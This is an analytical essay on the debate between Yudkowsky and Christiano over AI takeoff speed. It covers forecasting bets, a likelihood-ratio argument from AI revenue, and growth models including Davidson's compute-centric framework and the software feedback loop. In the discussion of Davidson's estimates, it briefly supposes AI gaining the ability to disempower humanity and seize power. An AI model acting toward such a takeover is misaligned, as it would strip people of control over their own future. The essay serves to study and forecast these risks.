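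The other bet they considered was on economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent within a single year before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, compared with the usual 3 or 4 percent. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, and thought this would be hard unless a persuasive language model was used to swing public opinion behind building more houses. He did not consider 10 percent growth impossible on his own view, but agreed that if AI clearly caused it, events would look much more like Christiano's forecast. They left the terms for later because Christiano could collect as soon as the growth arrived, while Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended.

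Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an earlier event that Yudkowsky could win on, and considered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before the world economy had sustained growth of 7 percent a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40 percent if the world had only about five years left, and 65 percent if it had longer. On these numbers, a proof before such growth was at most about twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so it would be only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Within days of giving his estimate, Christiano said that an early proof would not surprise him much.

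### What Shulman and Cotra added about investment

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-run effects of AI, used figures to dispute the regulation argument. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* covers the US economy sector by sector. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and the law already allowed robotic factories. Software was worth close to half a trillion, and almost nobody regulated how companies wrote it. Finance was worth over a trillion, with room for AI in sales and management. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and serve more clients. Shulman thought very capable chatbots working across these sectors could more than double output.

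Yudkowsky replied that this list included only things going well and no disasters. He thought the same reasoning in early 2020 would have predicted that some country would rush Covid vaccines to buyers well before American regulators approved them. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, and that past growth figures already include the normal amount of human stupidity. He also called AI companions a misleading example, since the big technology companies' ordinary products offered a market more than ten times as large. Shulman had the stronger argument about revenue. Yudkowsky's examples show that regulators can block an obvious benefit, but most of the examples come from the sectors where regulators have the most power.

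Cotra made a similar point about business operations that customers never see, such as chip design, software development and shipping logistics. Google was already using machine learning to share work among its chips, and no regulator had objected. Yudkowsky thought that use would soon reach its limit. He considered a much better Codex far more important, but doubted that even ten times as many programmers would raise world output much.

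Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that buyers would get more value from the chips than they paid for them. Yudkowsky found this relatively plausible, because it could happen on what he called the economic fringes while the rest of the economy stayed much the same. He also applied Christiano's mechanism to GPT-3, which had cost $12 million to train and had led to some revenue and to Codex. By that reasoning, somebody should be willing to pay $120 million for its successor two years later. If better algorithms doubled the value of each unit of computing every year, the successor would have 40 times as much effective computing power, or about 30 times if the doubling took 16 months, as Shulman thought. Yudkowsky granted that scores on standard tests might rise as predicted, but thought the new model might still not seem much smarter to talk to.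 Revenue would then have paid for more computing power without producing a much more useful system.

In 2021, Shulman, who was on Christiano's side of the argument, thought that broadly human-level AGI would lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, but that "tons of economic value is likely to leak out before that". He expected weaker systems to make up for some of their lack of general intelligence with advantages such as vast experience. Unlike the main debate, his forecast combined large earnings from weak AI with a very fast takeoff.

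By the end of the follow-ups, each man had named observations that would count for the other.

| Observation | Which view it would favour | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| One AGI project costs more than $50 billion | Christiano's, weakly | Yudkowsky |
| One AGI project costs $10 trillion | Christiano's, by perhaps 20 to 1 | Yudkowsky |
| Fairly good programmers ordinarily earn $20 million a year | Christiano's | Yudkowsky |
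| The AI industry as a whole grows slowly | Yudkowsky's | Christiano |
| AI can replace programmers completely, but investment in improving it stays small | Yudkowsky's | Christiano |
| A DeepMind demonstration creates value worth ten times the lab's research costs | Yudkowsky's | Christiano |

Someone who started at even odds and applied a ratio of 20 to 1 would end up at about 95 percent for Christiano's view. But Yudkowsky gave that ratio for the cost of a single project, while Christiano's figure of around $10 trillion covered the whole effort, including chip factories and data centres. Christiano added that a fast takeoff becomes significantly more likely as that total falls.

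In 2021, Christiano said that a small AI industry would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, even though Yudkowsky had not predicted one. His reason was that he was forecasting growth to absurd levels, while Yudkowsky's view was consistent with either outcome. By the same logic, rapid growth in AI sales is evidence for Christiano's view. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely such growth was under Yudkowsky's view, which Yudkowsky never said.

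### How much of the later reply was on record

Discontinuists now say that weak AI can earn a great deal and a jump can still follow. Yudkowsky made the core of this argument before AI was earning large revenue. In his commentary on Christiano's essay, he granted that a company might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months before the end of the world, and that industries sometimes earn money on the way to their greatest invention. He asked what difference that would make if everyone died anyway. He also said that a trillion dollars of AI research could come before a jump from an unexpected direction.

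The claim that today's revenue comes from the wrong kind of AI goes back to the same month. Yudkowsky did not expect developers to reach AGI by adding more layers to existing networks, and thought it would take at least one more big insight, perhaps as many as four. In another conversation in the series, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how deep learning had produced powerful abilities without recursive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky had not foreseen when he debated Hanson. He thought it reasonable to suspect that another such surprise might come before AGI.

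He gave the hundred-billion-dollar companion industry as an example of something that would not surprise him, not as a ceiling. He objected to trillions and took no position on the amounts in between. He thought the profits would likely come from the edges of the economy, and he did not forecast that general-purpose AI would sell widely to ordinary businesses. He also said that the world might end before most AI labs had paid for themselves. When Christiano asked whether he was predicting that AI companies would never be worth tens of trillions of dollars, he did not answer directly, but mentioned that he believed a colleague with similar views had bought shares in them.

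The later reply also omits his 2021 reason for expecting weak AI to have little economic effect, which was regulation. If companies everywhere are paying for AI that writes their software, regulation has not kept it out of that market, and anyone who relied on the regulation argument should count this as a mistake. That mistake is about how freely weak AI can be sold, which is a separate question from whether AGI will arrive suddenly.

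Revenue of the present size is not much evidence for Christiano's view either. He gave no dates for when AI revenue would reach the trillions, and he thought the first few hundred billion a year could come out of technology companies' existing budgets. Both men had allowed for AI sales of about $100 billion a year. They disagreed about sales in the trillions. Christiano expected them before any takeoff, while Yudkowsky thought his own model all but ruled them out, unless the money came from something like AI companions.

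## The 2023 argument that each rise in revenue counts against a fast takeoff

In 2023, Christiano put numbers on the disagreement about earnings before AGI. He guessed that large, general-purpose deep-learning systems would bring in about $1 billion that year, and he expected $10 billion within two or three years. He thought existing technology could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress or changes in regulation. He considered even the first $1 billion evidence against a fast takeoff, and he said people who expected one, particularly Yudkowsky, were "not owning the predictions of their view".

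He compared the probability under each view that AI revenue would reach a given level before takeoff. If gradualists are right, revenue must pass $1 billion a year on its way to tens of trillions, so the probability of reaching $1 billion before takeoff is close to 1. If discontinuists are right, takeoff could begin when revenue is much lower than tens of trillions, but they had not said at what level.

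Christiano therefore supplied a range himself, from $10 million a year, which he associated with ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, a little short of what gradualists expect. He spread the probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, so each of its six tenfold steps got a sixth. Takeoff was as likely to begin between $10 million and $100 million as between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Each time revenue rises through one of these steps without a takeoff, the discontinuist view loses the sixth assigned to that step.

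### The arithmetic

Let *R* be yearly AI revenue in dollars. If revenue reaches *R* without a takeoff, the share of the discontinuists' probability that survives is

1 − (log10 *R* − 7)/6

The 7 is the base-10 logarithm of $10 million, and the 6 is the number of tenfold steps. At $1 billion, the logarithm is 9 and the surviving share is two thirds. Gradualists gave this outcome a probability of about 1, so the likelihood ratio in their favour is 1 divided by two thirds, or 1.5. At $100 billion, the surviving share is one third and the ratio is 3. At about $131 billion, roughly the leading AI companies' combined run rate in late 2026, the logarithm is 11.12, the surviving share is 0.314 and the ratio is 3.2.

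To use the ratio, a reader converts a starting probability into odds and divides by 3.2. A 90 percent probability of a fast takeoff corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Dividing gives 2.8 to 1, or 74 percent.

| Revenue reached without takeoff | Surviving share | Likelihood ratio | Began at 50% | Began at 90% | Began at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.67 | 1.5 | 40% | 86% | 99% |
| $10 billion | 0.50 | 2 | 33% | 82% | 98% |
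| $100 billion | 0.33 | 3 | 25% | 75% | 97% |
| $131 billion | 0.31 | 3.2 | 24% | 74% | 97% |
| $1 trillion | 0.17 | 6 | 14% | 60% | 94% |

If two readers apply this evidence correctly, one who began 99 percent sure of a fast takeoff should still be almost as sure, while one who began undecided should now think it fairly unlikely.

The starting probability must not already account for any of the revenue. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Applying the full ratio of 3.2 would lower that to 14 percent. But if his estimate already accounted for the first $1 billion, only the rise from $1 billion to $131 billion is new. The surviving share fell from 0.67 to 0.31 over that range, a ratio of 2.1, which would lower one in three to 19 percent.

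The rise in revenue also changes what kind of fast takeoff to expect. At the outset, half of the probability of a fast takeoff lay below $10 billion a year. With revenue at $131 billion, all of it lies between that figure and $10 trillion, with a midpoint of about $1.1 trillion. The scheme no longer includes a surprise takeoff from a basement in a world that AI has barely affected. A takeoff at $2 trillion would still count as fast, although on a logarithmic scale it would be much nearer to the gradualists' forecast than to the basement scenario. A later participant in the debate expected something similar, with AI revenue passing $1 trillion before any system could easily take over the world. They called that closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's, even if revenue never reached the $10 trillion that Christiano had seemed to expect.

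### How much depends on the range

The result depends heavily on Christiano's range, which no discontinuist had endorsed. These are the likelihood ratios at $131 billion under other assumptions, all with an even spread on a logarithmic scale.

| Where a fast takeoff could begin | Likelihood ratio | Began at 50% | Began at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $1 trillion | 5.7 | 15% | 61% |
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3.2 | 24% | 74% |
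| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.4 | 29% | 79% |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 | 32% | 81% |
| $100 billion to $10 trillion | 1.06 | 48% | 89% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 50% | 90% |

Christiano offered to raise the upper end to $100 trillion, because by his usual definition a fast takeoff remains technically possible until AI revenue reaches about that level. He added that by $10 trillion the world would already have changed a great deal and be better prepared, which is much of what people hope for from a slow takeoff.

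In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that AI would earn trillions, so an upper end of $1 trillion is closer to his view, although he never said how likely the lower amounts were. Read literally, those doubts would make the evidence against him stronger than Christiano claimed.

If all the probability lies between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, today's revenue is no evidence. But this only postpones the update, because revenue of $3.2 trillion would rule out half of that probability. Christiano raised this possibility himself, and asked what principle would make $1 trillion possible for weak AI but $10 trillion impossible.

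The argument also assumes a logarithmic scale, which suits someone who is unsure of the answer's order of magnitude. If someone kept the range from $10 million to $10 trillion but gave every dollar the same probability, the ratio at $131 billion would be 1.01, and the argument would have almost no force. However, that spread puts 90 percent of the probability above $1 trillion, which makes it a confident forecast that weak AI will earn enormous sums. Hardly any discontinuists made that forecast before 2023.

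A less confident gradualist prediction would change the ratio less. If gradualists gave only a 90 percent chance to revenue of $131 billion before takeoff, because AI might have stalled for some other reason, the ratio would fall from 3.2 to 2.9.

### Energy conservation and the half-life of tritium

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AGI safe, rejected the procedure. He thought that no early form of AGI yet existed, language models included. He therefore took Christiano to be asking how much money a certain kind of ordinary software would make, and Byrnes's own belief in a fast takeoff had no bearing on that. In *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay, he still expects a sharp takeoff from a different and far more efficient kind of AI.

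Byrnes compared this belief with the law of conservation of energy, which does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be absurd to say that the law implicitly predicts a half-life anywhere from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, and then to doubt the law a little when it turns out to be about 12 years. Physicists get the half-life from other things they know. He said he would forecast AI revenue in the same way, from what the systems can do, what they might do later and how large the markets are.

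Byrnes was right that having no opinion is different from spreading probability evenly over the outcomes. But his analogy fails because gradualists predict the revenue, whereas someone who denies that energy is conserved can predict tritium's half-life no better than someone who accepts it. The measured half-life is equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the measurement is no evidence against conservation. Gradualists give a probability near 1 to weak AI earning $131 billion a year before takeoff, so that revenue is no evidence against discontinuists only if they were also nearly certain of it. If Byrnes had thought, for reasons unconnected with takeoff, that weak AI had a 50 percent chance of earning that much before AGI, the ratio would be about 2 in favor of gradualism.

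A person can therefore treat an observation as irrelevant to a hypothesis only if the observation is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. Conservation of energy meets this condition for tritium. The hypothesis of a fast takeoff meets it for AI revenue only if one adds a confident forecast, made on other grounds, that revenue would be high.

Christiano himself replied that a takeoff is fast, by definition, only if earlier AI has not already transformed the world. In his view, Byrnes could hold any opinion about AGI without forecasting revenue, but predicting a fast takeoff also meant predicting that the impact of earlier AI would stay below something like $10 trillion a year.

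Byrnes accepted this, though he expected the current kind of AI to level off at no more than roughly the importance of the internet, the car or the printing press. He called that "ridiculously impactful by everyday standards", but not enough to change how people should think about AGI. He estimated the internet's effect on the economy at more than $10 trillion, which Christiano doubted.

Christiano's reply shows that revenue must count against a fast takeoff at some point, but not that it already has, because a person can be certain that revenue from weak AI will pass $131 billion and stop growing before $10 trillion. Today's revenue should change someone's view only if they gave some probability to a lower plateau. Christiano pressed Byrnes for this probability, asking whether revenue of $10 billion or $100 billion would be no evidence at all.

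Byrnes replied that nobody reasonable could have predicted that AI short of AGI would never earn $1 billion a year. Translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists had used a poor free translation program in the 1990s. He thought the gradualists' controversial prediction was that AI would become a hundred-trillion-dollar industry, and that they deserved no credit for the obvious prediction that it would become a billion-dollar one. He admitted that he was making his own forecast in hindsight and guessing at what people used to find obvious.

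Accounting for his point moves the lower end of the range to $1 billion. The ratio at $1 billion drops from 1.5 to 1, so he was right that the revenue of 2023 need not have changed anyone's view. The ratio at $131 billion is still 2.1. That sum is more than twice the size of the translation industry he cited, so translation alone could not have made revenue of that size obvious.

Christiano also disputed how predictable the early sales had been. He had not known in advance that a network trained to imitate human text could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. He treated the revenue figure as a rough indicator of how general such systems had become, and said continued growth would make him more sceptical of any fundamental divide between them and AGI.

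Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by language models, including himself, should update on what the models could do. He thought revenue of $1 billion gave him no reason to update further, since it was tiny beside an information-technology industry of more than $1 trillion. If anything, the figure struck him as low. Treating revenue as further evidence risks counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has already updated on how useful the models are should expect the sales that follow, and should update again only if sales exceed that expectation.

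Byrnes could also have argued that no single year's revenue can separate the two sides if they always agree about the next year. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected to forecast the near future by extending existing trends. On Christiano's assumptions, however, they disagree slightly each year, and the disagreement accumulates. Each doubling of revenue removes about 5 percent of the discontinuists' original probability, which is too little to notice in a forecast. Seven doublings take revenue from $1 billion to $128 billion and remove 35 percent. A discontinuist who sees no risk of a plateau during those doublings loses no probability, but should be able to say when the risk begins.

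### Weak and strong cognition

Christiano asked why someone might put all the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Another participant in the 2023 discussion answered that such a person believes cognitive work comes in a weak kind and a strong kind, and that the weak kind can have far less impact. Where the impact of weak cognition levels off depends on what it can do. Translating that point into dollars requires further assumptions about markets and adoption, so high revenue does not directly contradict this model of cognition.

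According to this commenter, the right evidence is the AI's output. If a language model did something that weak cognition should not be able to do, believers in the divide would have to reconsider, but otherwise they have no reason to. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had responded this way, keeping his belief in the divide while becoming less certain about how much money weak cognition can make, on which he had never claimed much certainty. Yudkowsky could agree with Christiano that deep learning was automating "real human cognitive work" and still object that the phrase covers both work that leads to general intelligence and work that does not.

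This is a fair description of how someone might reason, but changing only the assumption about money is a mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 50 percent to gradualism, 30 percent to a divide in which weak cognition can earn little, and 20 percent to a divide in which it can earn a great deal. If AI revenue then reaches a level that the low-earning version rules out, the reader drops the 30 percent and rescales the other two figures to add up to 100.

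| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradualism | 50% | 71% |
| Divide, weak cognition earns little | 30% | 0% |
| Divide, weak cognition earns a great deal | 20% | 29% |

Everyone who still believes in the divide now also believes that weak cognition can earn a lot, as the commenter said of Yudkowsky. But total belief in the divide has fallen from 50 percent to 29 percent. The evidence counted directly against the assumption that weak cognition earns little, and the divide became less likely because part of its probability rested on that assumption. Its probability would have stayed the same only if the version with that assumption had started with none.

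The commenter agreed that gradualists deserved some credit for having put more probability on what happened. To judge how much, the commenter turned to a related estimate of Christiano's. He had argued that fast-growing revenue and investment, together with the automation of real cognitive work, were almost certain to appear if large deep-learning systems were going to transform the world. If they were not, he gave these observations a probability of perhaps 25 percent, which he considered generous. This is a likelihood ratio of at least 4. He said his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world had risen from 25 percent to 50 percent; a ratio of exactly 4 would have raised it to 57 percent.

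A ratio of 4 is two bits of evidence, since each bit doubles the odds. The commenter accepted the estimate and asked why Christiano would publicly rebuke people for not responding to two bits. Yudkowsky could say that he had updated by two bits and that a fast takeoff was still his leading hypothesis. The commenter had some sympathy with the criticism that Yudkowsky's starting probability was overconfident, but this was different from criticizing him for failing to update.

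Christiano answered that in messy subjects, a factor of two is about as much evidence as one normally gets between realistic alternatives. He noted that Yudkowsky scorned people who had given only a 50 percent chance to governments handling Covid as badly as they did, and their error was also a factor of two. Someone who starts at 99.9 percent and ignores every factor of two will never change their mind, although ten such factors would bring them down to 50 percent.

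Both of them have a point, and revenue alone is not enough to determine who should be persuaded. With Christiano's original range, revenue of $131 billion yields 1.7 bits of evidence against a discontinuity, enough to lower someone's confidence in one from 99.9 percent to 99.7 percent. The total reached one bit at $10 billion and would reach two at $316 billion, three at about $1.8 trillion, and ten only when revenue was within about 1.5 percent of the $10 trillion limit. A very confident discontinuist would therefore not get overwhelming evidence from revenue until just before the limit, which is a reason to justify that confidence separately.

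Christiano asked for such a justification. He had seen only vague accounts of the divide and wanted a description of tasks that language models could not do. He thought people who believed in the divide had generally been surprised by what language models achieved, and that their concrete forecasts had been wrong. If they would not say what they predicted, he would judge their view by his own understanding of what it implied. This seems reasonable if he treats the resulting ratio as his own estimate. The commenter was right that evidence about what AI can do bears more directly on the divide than sales figures, but only if somebody names the tasks beforehand.

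A later defender of the discontinuist side said that people had always expected the jump to come when AI could do AI research and improve itself, and that few had made strong predictions about the period before. They found the smoothness of progress so far mildly surprising. A mild surprise corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3.

### Kokotajlo's reading

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, accepted Christiano's ratio of 1.5 but explained it more simply. AGI had not arrived, and Yudkowsky, unlike Christiano, had thought it might have by then. On this reading, revenue only shows how far things have progressed without AGI.

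Christiano replied that "now" could not mean the year 2023. He had put the chance of transformative AI by 2023 at about 5 percent in 2010 and 2 percent in 2018, and he was not sure that Yudkowsky's dates were very different. If "now" meant the point at which AI had an impact of about $1 billion a year, he agreed with Kokotajlo. Put another way, he said, Yudkowsky expects weak AI to have little impact and Christiano expects it to have a lot, so every increase in its impact favours Christiano.

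The two descriptions give the same number but different pictures of a fast takeoff. As Kokotajlo understood Yudkowsky, the revenue of weak AI systems grows, perhaps at the rate so far, until somebody builds AGI and everything changes at once. AI might already be a ten-trillion-dollar industry by then, but AGI will probably arrive earlier, before weak AI has had time to grow that large. In Christiano's description, the revenue of weak AI levels off and stays small because the systems are weak.

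If time is the limit, the likelihood ratio depends on whether we measure progress towards AGI in dollars or in years. A discontinuist might have thought in 2023 that AGI was equally likely to arrive in any of the next 30 years, regardless of AI revenue. Three years later, a tenth of that probability would be gone and the likelihood ratio would be 1.1, even though revenue had grown more than a hundredfold. Christiano's argument gets a larger ratio by measuring in dollars, which makes more sense if the abilities that earn money are also steps towards AGI than if AGI is a separate invention.

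But fast revenue growth is also a problem for a discontinuist who measures in years. If revenue tripled every year from $131 billion, it would reach $10 trillion in about four years, and takeoff would then be slow by Christiano's standard unless AGI had arrived first. Most of the 30-year range would be too late. The imaginary discontinuist must expect either that AGI will arrive very soon or that revenue growth will slow sharply. Christiano thought the most realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without making any prediction about existing systems was to believe that AGI is close and that weaker AI can't grow quickly enough to matter before it comes. He said that if Byrnes put even odds on brain-like AGI within ten years, most of their disagreement would be about that. Fast revenue growth makes the case for a fast takeoff from short timelines harder to hold, because AGI has to arrive sooner.

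Kokotajlo added in passing that the same evidence should also move people from Yudkowsky towards those who think AGI is impossible, since they too expected no AGI at this level of revenue. Suppose a reader gives 40 percent to a fast takeoff, 40 percent to a slow one and 20 percent to none. A likelihood ratio of 3.2 against the fast takeoff changes these to 17, 55 and 28 percent. The slow takeoff is still exactly twice as probable as no takeoff, because the absence of AGI doesn't favor either over the other. High revenue could favor a slow takeoff over none, but only if those who think AGI is impossible had expected AI sales to level off early.

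He also wanted to drop the old argument and have people compare their settings for Davidson's economic model, which would force them to state numbers. Whether takeoff is fast or slow would then depend on their assumptions about training requirements, investment and automation.

### Whether the test is fair

Christiano himself raised the objection that it seems suspicious for every rise in revenue to favour his view when nothing short of takeoff could favour Yudkowsky's. He imagined Alice, who thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob, who thinks it will end at a random time between 0 and 1. The longer the world survives, the less likely Bob's view becomes. By time 0.5 the evidence favours Alice by 2 to 1, because Bob's view gave the world only a 50% chance of lasting that long. This is fair to Bob because he predicted that the end might come sooner.

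This is correct, and the possible updates average out. A reader might give a fast takeoff a 50 percent probability before revenue has passed $10 million. On Christiano's assumptions, there is a 66 percent chance that revenue will reach $131 billion without a takeoff, which would lower the reader's probability to 24 percent, and a 34 percent chance that takeoff will come earlier, which would raise it to 100 percent. Weighted by their chances, these two results average 50 percent, so the expected change is zero. The reader is more likely to see evidence against a fast takeoff, which comes in small pieces, than evidence for it, which comes all at once and might come too late for anyone to use.

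However, Christiano conceded more than he needed to. His calculation uses only the level of revenue, not how long it stays there. If AI sales stalled at $200 billion a year for five years, gradualists would have trouble explaining it, while someone who believes in weak and strong cognition could say that weak cognition had reached its limit. If such a stall had a 20 percent chance on the gradualist view and a 50 percent chance on the other, it would favour a fast takeoff by 2.5 to 1, nearly enough to cancel the evidence from revenue so far. Christiano had accepted the principle in 2021, when he said that a small AI industry would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

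## Growth models in which high revenue comes before a fast takeoff

Christiano's probability argument takes the revenue at which a fast takeoff could begin as unknown. Growth models calculate it from assumptions about how fast AI improves and how AI labor combines with human labor. In several of these models, annual AI revenue reaches trillions of dollars before a takeoff that still counts as fast.

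### Constant growth in AI output

The simplest model, from Christiano's reply in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, is the one already used to illustrate the output test, in which AI substitutes perfectly for people. Holding human output fixed at 1 makes it easy to solve. If AI output is *A* and grows by a factor of *g* each year, world output rises from 1 + *A* to 1 + *gA* over a year. It doubles when

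1 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*), which gives *A* = 1/(*g* − 2)

The first one-year doubling starts when AI output reaches this level, and the output test is whether world output had already doubled over the preceding four years. If *g* is 2 or less, output never doubles within a year.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | World output then | World output four years earlier | Growth over those four years |
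|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.05 | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.01 | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.00 | 1.1 times |

Takeoff is slow if AI output grows 2.5-fold a year and fast if it grows fourfold. The threshold is about 2.97-fold, or about 3.2-fold if human output grows by 3 percent a year, because human growth helps complete the four-year doubling. AI output that grows much faster than threefold a year therefore points to a fast takeoff.

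In a world economy of about $100 trillion, if AI output grew fourfold a year, it would be $50 trillion at the start of the one-year doubling. If it grew tenfold, it would be $12.5 trillion. Both takeoffs are fast by the output test, and both follow enormous earnings. Neither involves a discontinuity, since AI output grows by the same factor every year. It is a small part of the economy until the last few years.

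Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year when he wrote this. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by the output test, from 30 percent to 40 or 50 percent. Almost all of that probability was on cases that narrowly met the test. He gave less than 10 percent to the kind of scenario Yudkowsky's side had in mind, in which AI skips the intermediate stages.

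He expected takeoff to be slower than the formula implies. Factories and computers take time to build, and doubling the number of researchers does not double the results. Rapid growth in investment has also driven AI progress, and that growth is harder to sustain once investment reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

He also saw reasons takeoff might be faster. Few people work on AI research, so if half of all AI labour went into it, progress would speed up noticeably once AI could do the work of millions of people, even if it could not yet match the billions who work in the wider economy. Each additional AI might also become more valuable as AI improves, which would make AI's total output grow faster.

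### Substitutes and complements

The formula changes if people and AI produce more together than they would separately. One way to model this is to add the square roots of human and AI output and square the total. When AI output is 1 percent of human output, world output is 1.21 times human output, compared with 1.01 times under perfect substitution. AI noticeably raises world output much earlier, so a four-year doubling is more likely to come first.

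If AI output grows fourfold a year, world output grows by a factor of 2.7 in the four years before the one-year doubling under imperfect substitution, compared with 1.5 under perfect substitution. Takeoff is therefore slow instead of fast, and the annual growth factor for AI output above which takeoff is fast rises from about 3 to about 5.6.

Christiano thought even modest complementarity would slow takeoff significantly. One source is that AI handles short tasks better than long projects, which leaves the long ones to people. He gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Another participant in the discussion thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but said they would find a slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind.

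Christiano's view of revenue depends on the same assumption. He thought the biggest question was probably how large AI revenue would get before transformative AI, and that a slow takeoff was very likely if it reached tens of trillions of dollars. But under perfect substitution and fourfold growth, a fast takeoff begins when AI output is $50 trillion, so his conclusion holds only with slower growth or some complementarity.

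The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and 2 in the square-root example. When it is below 1, the tasks that AI can't do limit total output, so adding more AI eventually stops raising it. Growth then depends mainly on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

Automating all work need not make output double within a year. *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises simulations by Korinek and Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years and growth rises to about 18 percent a year, enough to double output in a little over four years. If full automation comes within five years instead, output doubles every four years. The output test does not apply at those rates, even though machines could do all the work.

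### Davidson's compute-centric model

Kokotajlo wanted both sides to use the model in Davidson (2023), *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Davidson assumed that AI's abilities rise continuously with effective compute, which is the computation used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The model estimates the length of capability takeoff, the period in which AI goes from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them. A task counts once automating it would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

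Davidson's best guess is that full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation. Covering that gap takes 5.7 years if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold a year. Davidson expected growth between these rates.

One is investment. AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since roughly half of the $100 trillion world economy goes to workers. Annual spending at the time was about $100 billion on chip research and $20 billion on AI software research, so investors would have a strong reason to spend more. According to Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, the model assumes a single "wakeup" date, after which spending grows about as fast as wartime munitions production. Davidson guessed that the date would be around 2034. In 2023, Alexander thought this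 was far too late and that the wakeup would be gradual.

The other reason is that AI speeds up AI research. By the time AI can do 20 percent of tasks in the wider economy, Davidson expects it to do 20 to 40 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which would make research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The effect grows as AI takes on more of the work. In simulations, this speedup shortens the time from 20 percent to full automation by a factor of about 2.5.

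These are Davidson's probabilities for the length of takeoff, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. The middle column gives the probabilities if training AGI takes about a hundred-thousandth of the computation in the main estimate. The last column is for automation of AI research instead of the whole economy.

| Takeoff takes less than | Main estimate | If AGI is much easier to train | AI research only |
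|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Takeoff is faster when AGI is easier to train because the gap between partial and full automation can't be as large. It is slower in the last column because it is measured from an earlier point. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks, automation of AI research is already well under way.

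Davidson assigned only about a 6 percent probability to a substantial discontinuity near human ability, meaning a sudden jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Most of his probability of a takeoff within a year therefore comes from continuous but very steep growth.

Davidson also drew on the model to estimate AI's economic impact before takeoff, giving about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year when it first became able to disempower humanity. Adding that much requires automating only about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, and Davidson expected AI to be capable of at least 60 percent by then. Companies would be working hard to make money from AI, and people would be trying to stop it from seizing power.

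These estimates imply a substantial chance of both high revenue and a fast takeoff. If the probability of a takeoff within a year is 25 percent and the probability of an impact below $3 trillion is 15 percent, then the probability of a takeoff within a year that follows an impact above $3 trillion is at least 10 percent. Davidson warned that the numbers were not robust and that the 15 percent was especially uncertain.

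In the remaining cases, AI could do valuable work but does not yet do it for customers. Firms may take years to adopt a system that could pay for itself within a year. Labs may also use their best AI for research instead of selling it, and Davidson did not count that work towards the $3 trillion. A lab would probably still sell some of this AI to attract investors, though, and other companies might specialise in serving customers.

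Research automation now seems to be further ahead of the wider economy than Davidson expected. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. By contrast, combined AI revenue is about $131 billion, less than 0.3 percent of workers' pay worldwide. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because revenue understates AI's value and part of a lab's work is easy to automate. But the gap is large, and it makes a fast takeoff that begins inside a lab more plausible than it would be if automation were advancing equally everywhere.

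### The software feedback loop

Later work focuses on this possibility. Davidson's 2023 model includes chip research, rising spending and partial automation. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone once AI has fully automated AI research.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work one chip can do, rises with the total research done so far to the power *r*. To double efficiency, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), which is 1.41 when *r* is 2 and 2.69 when *r* is 0.7. Each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes

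2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

times as long as the last. The factor is 0.71 when *r* is 2 and 1.35 when *r* is 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months in the first case, and 8.1, 10.9 and 14.6 months in the second. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months.

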